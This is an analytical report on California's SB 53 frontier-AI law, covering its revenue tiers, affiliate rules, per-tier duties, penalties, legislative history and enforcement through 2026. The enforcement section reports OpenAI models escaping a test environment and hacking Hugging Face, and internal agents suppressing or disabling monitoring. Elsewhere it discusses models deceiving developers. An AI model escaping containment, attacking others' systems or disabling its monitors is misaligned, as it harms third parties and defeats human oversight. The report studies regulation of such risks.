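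Anthropic is an example of a lab with rich minority shareholders. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold non-voting shares. Under the arrangements described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, an independent trust generally elects most of the directors. A company organised by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Amazon and Google are therefore probably not affiliates, even though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts their stakes at more than $300 billion.

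A regulator could also point to Anthropic's commitments to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google on cloud computing, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Rule 405 recognises control by contract, and a supplier has some influence over a lab that depends on its chips. But an ordinary supply contract does not let the supplier choose the lab's managers or policies.

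### Booked revenue and run rate

Subdivision (j) uses the revenue a company actually had in the calendar year, often called booked revenue. AI companies often announce annualised revenue, or run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. By that method, a lab that takes in $100 million in December has a run rate of $1.2 billion, even if it earned very little in the spring. Run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and companies define it differently.

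The two can be far apart when a company grows quickly. Suppose a lab's run rate rises exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every month, from S at the start of the year to E at the end. Its booked revenue for the year is:

R = (E − S) / ln(E / S)

The formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm, adds up the revenue earned at every moment of the year. If the run rate rises from $100 million to $1.2 billion over the year, the lab earns $1,100 million / ln(12), or about $443 million. It therefore stays in the smaller tier throughout the following year, even though its run rate is more than twice the threshold when that year begins.

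The path of growth matters as well as the start and end points. If the same lab had increased its run rate by an equal amount each month, it would have booked $650 million in revenue and been a large frontier developer.

| Run rate over the year | How it grows | Booked revenue | Tier the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1.2 billion | Exponentially | $443 million | Smaller |
| $100 million to $1.2 billion | In a straight line | $650 million | Large |
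| $100 million to $1.4 billion | Exponentially | $493 million | Smaller |
| $100 million to $1.5 billion | Exponentially | $517 million | Large |

The delay can last more than a year. In the first example, the lab's run rate passes $500 million in late August. If it keeps growing at the same pace, its revenue for the next year reaches $500 million by mid-April and about $5.3 billion by December. It becomes a large frontier developer only on the following 1 January, about 16 months after its run rate passed the threshold.

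Anthropic followed a similar path. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it out of the large tier all year, assuming that Amazon and Google did not control it in 2024 either.

The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Anthropic explodează* (2025), put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion at the end of May. By the end of June, the company had booked $1,163 million in revenue for the year, more than twice the $500 million threshold.

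Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below $500 million, but its operating loss of $2.98 billion that year implies operating costs of about $3.4 billion. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars a year on AI and still be in the tier meant for smaller companies. By the time SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's 2025 revenue had put it far above the threshold.

The lag gives a growing company time to prepare. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises developers approaching the thresholds to start building compliance systems well in advance. Early preparation matters most for a company that finishes the year with revenue close to $500 million, because its accountants may not know the final figure until February or March, and SB 53 has no grace period for a company that becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January.

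### Acquisitions, sales and falling revenue

A company's own revenue can change its tier only at the start of a year, but an acquisition might change it immediately. Suppose a group with $5 billion in annual revenue buys a lab with $30 million in annual revenue on 1 July 2027. For the rest of 2027, the test uses revenue from 2026, when the group did not own the lab, so the group's revenue might not count toward the lab's tier until 2028.

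The better reading is that the lab becomes large on the day of the purchase. The legislators defined affiliates in the present tense, as those "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, and used the past tense only for revenue. On this reading, a lab identifies its current affiliates and adds their revenue from last year to its own. The lab could respond that it and the group did not "collectively" have any revenue in 2026, because they had no connection then. If a court agreed, the lab would stay in the smaller tier until January 2028.

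It would then be unclear how much of the buyer's 2027 revenue to count. This makes no difference for a $5 billion group, but it could for a smaller buyer. If the buyer earns $700 million a year, spread evenly, counting its revenue only from 1 July gives a total of $380 million, including the lab's $30 million. Counting the full year gives $730 million. The Small Business Administration counts the full period even if the companies became affiliates partway through, and the present-tense reading of SB 53 gives the same result.

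Conversely, if a group sells a lab with $30 million in revenue to independent owners on 1 July, the lab moves to the smaller tier that day under the present-tense reading. The same might happen if the group keeps most of the economic value but gives up the votes, as long as it does not keep control through a contract.

A company can also return to the smaller tier without changing owners. If an independent lab earns $620 million in 2026 and $480 million in 2027, it is a large frontier developer throughout 2027 and in the smaller tier throughout 2028. If it earns $510 million in 2028, it is large again in 2029. SB 53 does not average revenue over several years, so a company with revenue near $500 million could switch tiers every January.

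A company whose revenue falls below $500 million would still have the act's duties for smaller frontier developers, because frontier-developer status has no end date. It would presumably also remain liable for any violation it committed while it was large, since otherwise it could escape a penalty by shrinking.

### How outsiders can check a company's revenue

Companies listed on a US stock exchange publish audited accounts, so anyone can look up their revenue. If a listed company with more than $500 million in revenue controls a lab, the lab meets the revenue test regardless of its own sales. Whether the company controls the lab may depend on private agreements about votes and board seats.

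Private companies in the United States usually do not have to publish their accounts, and SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state their revenue or declare their tier. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a frontier AI framework, which every large frontier developer must do. A developer that has not published one may believe its revenue is below the $500 million threshold, or it may be breaking the law.

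Public figures can also arrive late. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share-sale filing, and the public version appeared on 26 October. Its official 2025 revenue, which determined its tier for 2026, therefore became public nearly ten months into that year. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Both companies were so far above the threshold that rough estimates were enough, but journalists have less reason to pursue the accounts of a lab with $450 million in revenue.

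An outsider can sometimes work out a company's tier from its run rate alone. If a company's revenue grew throughout the year, its booked revenue for that year must be lower than its December run rate. A growing lab that ends the year with a run rate of $450 million is therefore below the $500 million threshold, unless its affiliates' revenue brings the total above it.

A high run rate early in the year can show that a developer's revenue will exceed $500 million. If Anthropic's run rate was $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and did not fall, it would book at least $1.5 billion in the remaining nine months. An outsider could therefore have predicted in April 2025 that it would be a large frontier developer in 2026. This doesn't work for a lab that announces only a December run rate of, say, $1.2 billion, because its booked revenue for the year could be above or below $500 million.

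These estimates are only as accurate as the run rates that companies announce or leak. California's Attorney General can get better evidence by demanding a company's financial records in an investigation.

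## Which California duties fall on every frontier developer, and which only on large ones?

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to provide a basic release report and incident reports, and bars it from making false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliating against whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must produce the framework and regular risk summaries and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, even for breaches of duties that both tiers share.

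The table follows the signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code, and the other sections are in the Business and Professions Code.

| Duty or consequence | Section | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with seven basic items | 22757.12(c)(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | 22757.12(c)(2) | No | Yes |
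| Incident reports within 15 days, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 22757.13(c) | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about following its own framework | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | No | Yes |
| No gagging of or retaliation against covered employees, and notice of their rights | 1107.1(a), (b), (d) | Yes | Yes |
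| Anonymous internal reporting channel | 1107.1(e) | No | Yes |
| Published framework, compliance with it and yearly review | 22757.12(a), (b) | No | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for the state | 22757.12(d) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | 22757.15 | No | Yes |

The incident reporting duty in section 22757.13 applies to every frontier developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it too narrowly, as a duty of large frontier developers.

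### The basic transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages, kinds of output, and intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

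None of these items concerns safety testing. A start-up could fit them on one page or include them in a system card, the longer document many labs publish with a new model to describe its abilities and tests.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so publishing its weights counts. Sharing it with outsiders mainly to get help developing or evaluating it does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. A lab could therefore use a frontier model internally without having to publish a transparency report.

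The legislators did not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A smaller developer has no framework, so it must judge each update without a written standard. If it adds image output to a text model, one of the seven items in its report changes, and a new report is the safe course. Further training that makes the model much better at hacking could also be a substantial modification, but the new report might differ from the old one only in its release date.

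Developers in both tiers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule matters mainly to large developers, because their reports contain more sensitive information.

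### Incident reports

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The summary at the start of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. Suppose a model deceives its developer on 1 March in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and the staff find out on 20 May. The report is due by 4 June under the statute, but it would have been due in mid-March under the committee's wording.

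The report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Developers file through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on the website of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers can submit their internal-use summaries through the same page.

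If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The committee read this duty as separate from the 15-day report. In its example, a developer that finds its model helped someone make a biological weapon alerts law enforcement at once and still has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer might argue that the 24-hour warning replaces the later report, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The committee's reading makes more sense, because without the later report, a call to a local police station would not reach the state office that collects the reports.

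SB 53 does not require smaller developers to monitor their models for incidents, and the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers one. A lab that keeps few records of what its model does may never discover that the model deceived it. Large developers have less room to avoid looking for incidents, because their frameworks must cover how they identify and respond to them.

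The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer could then comply by telling the office that it intends to follow the federal rule and then following it.

### Statements about risk and protection for employees

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A start-up would break this rule if it announced that outside scientists had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons when nobody had. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a lab that honestly reports a careful test is probably exempt even if the test later turns out to be flawed. A smaller developer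 can also avoid breaking the rule by saying nothing about catastrophic risk, since SB 53 does not require it to publish any risk assessment.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify, but an accountant would not. The definition also excludes contractors.

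A developer may not use a contract or a company policy to stop a covered employee from reporting certain concerns, and it may not retaliate against an employee who reports them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. Section 1107.1 protects reports to four kinds of recipient:

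- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office handles incident reports. An employee who writes to that office, or who is not a covered employee, may still be protected by Labor Code section 1102.5, an older and more general whistleblower law that SB 53 leaves in place.

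Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can keep a notice posted in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote employees, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

The same section of the Labor Code also covers an internal reporting channel, but subdivision (e) requires one only of large frontier developers. They must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a particular officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

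The law still protects an employee of a smaller developer who raises a concern with a manager, but the company does not have to offer an anonymous way to do so. The employee can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which must keep callers' identities confidential during its initial review.

### The framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that covers its frontier models. It must describe its approach to ten topics, which fall into four groups:

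- **Dangerous abilities.** The developer explains the thresholds it uses to decide when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside experts to check its work.
- **Security and incidents.** It describes how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
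- **Internal use.** It explains how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- **Upkeep.** It explains how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, when it updates the framework, and how managers make sure that staff carry it out.

The committee wrote that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside testers could cover that topic by saying so. But if it promises in its framework that outside testers will examine every model, it has to keep the promise.

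A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard on 1 June, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 June, and publish the change and its justification on 1 July. A court might decide that the developer had to follow the old version until it published the new one, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

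### Risk summaries

When a large developer releases a frontier model, its transparency report must contain the seven basic items plus summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. For example, a smaller lab's report could state that a model works in French, while a large lab's report could also include the results of tests of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

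These reports cover only models that the developer releases. The committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and legislators added a separate rule for internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

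The public cannot obtain these summaries through a public records request. The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to see them.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't done one has nothing to summarise. However, its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, and skipping a promised assessment would break that framework.

### The civil penalty

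Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the text, which begins "A large frontier developer". A smaller developer that does not publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek this penalty from it.

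The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. It is less clear whether a court would count one violation or several if a developer operated for ten months without a framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on severity and duration. The statute lists only severity, although a long breach could reasonably count as more severe.

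Even the maximum penalty, $1 million, is small for the companies it is most likely to affect. It is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and OpenAI took in that much about every 40 minutes in 2025.

The penalty also does not cover the whistleblower rules, because it applies only to documents required by the transparency chapter and breaches of that chapter. The Attorney General therefore cannot seek it against a large developer that fails to set up an anonymous channel, which a different part of the law requires.

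### What backs the smaller tier's duties

The clearest legal risk for a smaller developer is a lawsuit over its treatment of a covered employee. If a safety researcher tells the Attorney General that her lab released a frontier model without a transparency report, and the lab fires her for it, she can sue under section 1107.1. If she wins, the court can order the lab to pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

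A fired whistleblower first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the order would stay in effect if the lab appealed.

This protection does little to enforce the duty to publish. If the researcher won her case over her dismissal, that would not make the lab publish its report. If no employee complains, or the lab does not retaliate, there is no case. The Attorney General would know about the missing report but could not seek a penalty for it under SB 53.

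The Attorney General might be able to use other state laws against smaller developers. Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts have long allowed plaintiffs to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General could argue that a smaller developer breaks this law when it skips its transparency report or hides an incident.

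The developer could reply that using a general law to penalise a smaller developer would defeat the legislators' choice to penalise only large ones. The Attorney General could point out that section 22757.15 governs only "a civil penalty described in this section", and so does not limit penalties under other laws. It is uncertain which argument would win.

The Attorney General would have a stronger case over false statements. A lab that misleads customers about the safety of its model may be engaging in a fraudulent practice whether or not SB 53 applies.

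### One model released by two labs

Suppose two independent labs train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations each and release them on 1 March 2027. One lab had $80 million in revenue in 2026 and the other had $800 million. Both are frontier developers, but only the second is a large frontier developer.

| | Lab with $80 million | Lab with $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes in general | Nothing | Its framework, with a justification for any material change |
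| Publishes at release | Seven basic items | Seven basic items and four risk summaries |
| Files with the state | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents and internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Provides to covered employees | Notice of their rights | Notice of their rights and an anonymous reporting channel |
| Risks for breaking the rules | Whistleblower suits, and possibly action under other state laws | The same, plus up to $1 million per violation |

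If tests before the release show that the model can give expert-level help with a nerve agent, the larger lab must compare the result with the thresholds in its framework, apply any safeguards it promised there, and summarise the assessment and its results in the transparency report.

The smaller lab did not have to run the test. If it ran the test anyway, it may release the model without disclosing the result, as long as it does not mislead anyone about the risk. It also has no incident to report, because discovering a dangerous ability in a test is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Its employees can still warn the Attorney General, and the lab may not punish a covered employee for doing so.

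If something goes wrong later, both labs have the same duties. For example, if each lab discovers in May that its model deceived staff in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, each has 15 days to report it.

If both labs miss that deadline, publish no transparency report and falsely claim to have tested for catastrophic risks, each has broken three rules. The larger lab could owe $3 million, about 0.4% of its revenue, if a court counts three violations. The smaller lab would owe no civil penalty under SB 53. Under the same cap, three violations could cost it 3.75% of its revenue, which is one reason to set a lower cap for small companies but not a strong reason to exempt them from penalties altogether.

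### Enforcement and compliance up to December 2026

The first public accusation came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, the framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

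OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

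The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

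SB 53's good-faith exemption would not fully protect OpenAI even if OpenAI's reading was reasonable. The exemption covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it does not mention the separate duty to follow the framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty for an honest mistake, though the penalty would probably be small because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

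The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty over the release appears to have followed by early December 2026. A smaller developer could not face the same accusation, because SB 53 does not require it to have a framework.

The second major test came in July, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

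LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the four kinds of incident did not apply, but thought the attack might meet part of the definition of the fourth, deception of the developer. The models were in a cybersecurity test at the time, so the exclusion for evaluations might apply, but a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the company running it.

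*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed this gap on the choice of a narrower law over his vetoed bill. On 21 August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage.

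Attorney General Rob Bonta then turned to older laws, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November for alleged public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

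Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. The claims they describe do not depend on a company's revenue, so the Attorney General could bring similar ones against a smaller developer. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a case about deceptive statements to the public could involve many more.

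The lawsuit also raises a newer incident. Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to the deception category than the attack on Hugging Face, because the conduct was aimed at the company's own monitoring. If the incident met the rest of that definition, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI did so, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

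The same secrecy makes overall compliance hard to measure. The public can check whether a large developer has published a framework and whether a new model came with a transparency report, but nobody outside the government can count the incident reports or see whether the internal-use summaries arrive on time. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

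CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's expert group recommended several changes in November, including cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, widening the range of incidents that developers must report, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. CalMatters' list does not include a penalty for smaller frontier developers.

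## How did California arrive at two tiers and $500 million?

California's legislators took the 10^26 compute threshold from a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. They added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025. On 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted, they raised it to $500 million and created the lower tier. They recorded that the revenue test was meant to spare start-ups, but their published analyses give no reason for the $500 million figure.

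### SB 1047 and the veto

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, at first had no financial threshold. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered it in April 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks. A developer with an efficient training method could therefore have come under the bill with far fewer operations.

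In its later form, SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defended the cost test because it made clear that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies, and argued that a developer that spends over $100 million on computing cannot present itself as a small company. The drawback was that developers would need to know the market price of computing to work out the exact threshold.

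The price per chip-hour can determine whether a training run meets the cost test. Chips running at 35% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second need about 79 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $159 million and meets the test. At $1.25, it costs about $99 million and doesn't, even though the resulting model is the same. A cost test therefore exempts more models as chips get cheaper.

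SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

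Newsom's point about smaller models is as much an argument against a revenue test as against a cost test, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has a revenue test. A poorly chosen threshold matters less in SB 53 because it affects who has to publish and report what, while in SB 1047 it would have determined who could release a model.

### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

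The group warned that no single threshold metric is adequate, because different AI systems pose different risks. It pointed to the EU's AI Act, which uses 10^25 operations as its default but also lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as a model's test results, its training cost or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The group wanted states to be able to change both their metrics and the threshold numbers.

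The group thought training compute might still be the most attractive of the cost measures, because dataset size and money spent are hard to compare between developers. But it said a compute threshold may work best as "an initial filter" that picks out, at little expense, developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

The working group was less supportive of generic developer-level thresholds, which it found "generally undesirable", according to a passage that trade groups quoted to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A test of company size may miss small companies such as DeepSeek, which can build influential and potentially risky models. It may also cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

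SB 53 largely avoids the problem of the huge newcomer, because the revenue test applies only to a company that has already started to train a frontier model. But a small company with a powerful model still escapes the heavier duties. DeepSeek is an imperfect example of this, because if it trained its models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, as outside estimates suggest, the compute threshold excludes it whatever its revenue.

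### The July drafts

SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, so the vote is not evidence of support for the tiers. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July. His office's press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described them as applying only to "a small number of well-resourced companies".

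The 8 July text had one tier, the "large developer", which meant anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the bill had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and the New York bill of the time. From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation, but the new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If he found that less well-resourced developers might also create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal, and covering them would take a new law.

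At that stage, the bill needed no separate test of wealth because, according to one of its findings, the 10^26 threshold captured only highly resourced developers who were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, likewise wrote that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies.

In its analysis for the 16 July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the working group's doubts about compute and said Wiener had agreed to add a second condition. Developers would also need annual gross revenue above $100 million in the preceding calendar year, a requirement meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee also deleted the finding that the compute threshold covered only rich developers.

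Adding a revenue test did not address the working group's complaint that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, because revenue is a worse one. The test reduced the number of companies with duties, but it did not make the law better at finding dangerous models. When the committee discussed scope, it did not mention the group's warning about company-size tests.

The $100 million figure came from Anthropic's proposal of 7 July, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which the committee cited in a footnote. The proposal suggested limiting transparency rules to the largest developers and invited start-ups to comment. Its two example cut-offs were annual revenue of about $100 million and annual research and development or capital spending of about $1 billion. The committee adopted only the revenue cut-off, so the July amendments would have placed no duties on a lab that spent billions of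 investors' money but had very little revenue.

In the same round of changes, the committee cut the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50 and gave developers 24 hours to report an incident that put lives in imminent danger. It also added yearly independent audits from 2030 and a scale of penalties.

### The September amendments

The amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, counted affiliates' revenue towards it, and split developers into two tiers. Frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer faced the heaviest duties in the July version. Those with $100 million or less, which that version had not covered, now had to publish a short release report, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules.

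Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, told legislators that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. He said the new duties for small developers brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. Those duties partly address the group's worry about missing small companies, although the law sets no civil penalty for violating them.

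The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this round of narrowing to "opposition concerns". Besides raising the revenue line, legislators:

- dropped the independent audits;
- reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology;
- excluded foundation models below the compute line;
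- limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made assessments of internal-use risk confidential, with summaries going to the state instead of the public;
- exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The final law lowered the highest possible penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it raised the cap for harmless, unknowing violations from $10,000 to $1 million. In the July amendments, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind already had a $1 million cap. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a document late, carried at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it without a penalty. The final law applies the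 $1 million cap to every violation, with the amount depending on severity, and has no grace period.

The table compares the four versions. All of them used the 10^26 line.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, after the 16 July amendments | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | None | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates |
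| Developers that met only the compute test | Outside the main rules | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Who could change the scope | A new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for repeat offences | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |

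The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded the Assembly's vote on 12 September as 45 to 7, before the roll call was available. Its analysis summarises the September amendments correctly, but it is a risky source for the bill's scope because it also reprints an outdated statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General can adjust who is covered.

### Supporters and opponents

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its supporters included labour unions, AI safety groups, Common Sense Media and the University of California. Anthropic was the only leading AI lab on the committee's list of supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the software trade group BSA opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it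 unless legislators amended it further.

In their joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They repeated Newsom's point that small companies can build dangerous models, and quoted the working group in support. Taken literally, this would put more companies under the full rules, even though the same groups were asking for lighter penalties and fewer disclosures. The letter also described the September text as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, although the text also had a tier for smaller developers.

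In July, the Chamber of Progress attacked SB 53 for using a $100 million compute-cost threshold, but the 8 July text had no such threshold. The group may have been thinking of SB 1047.

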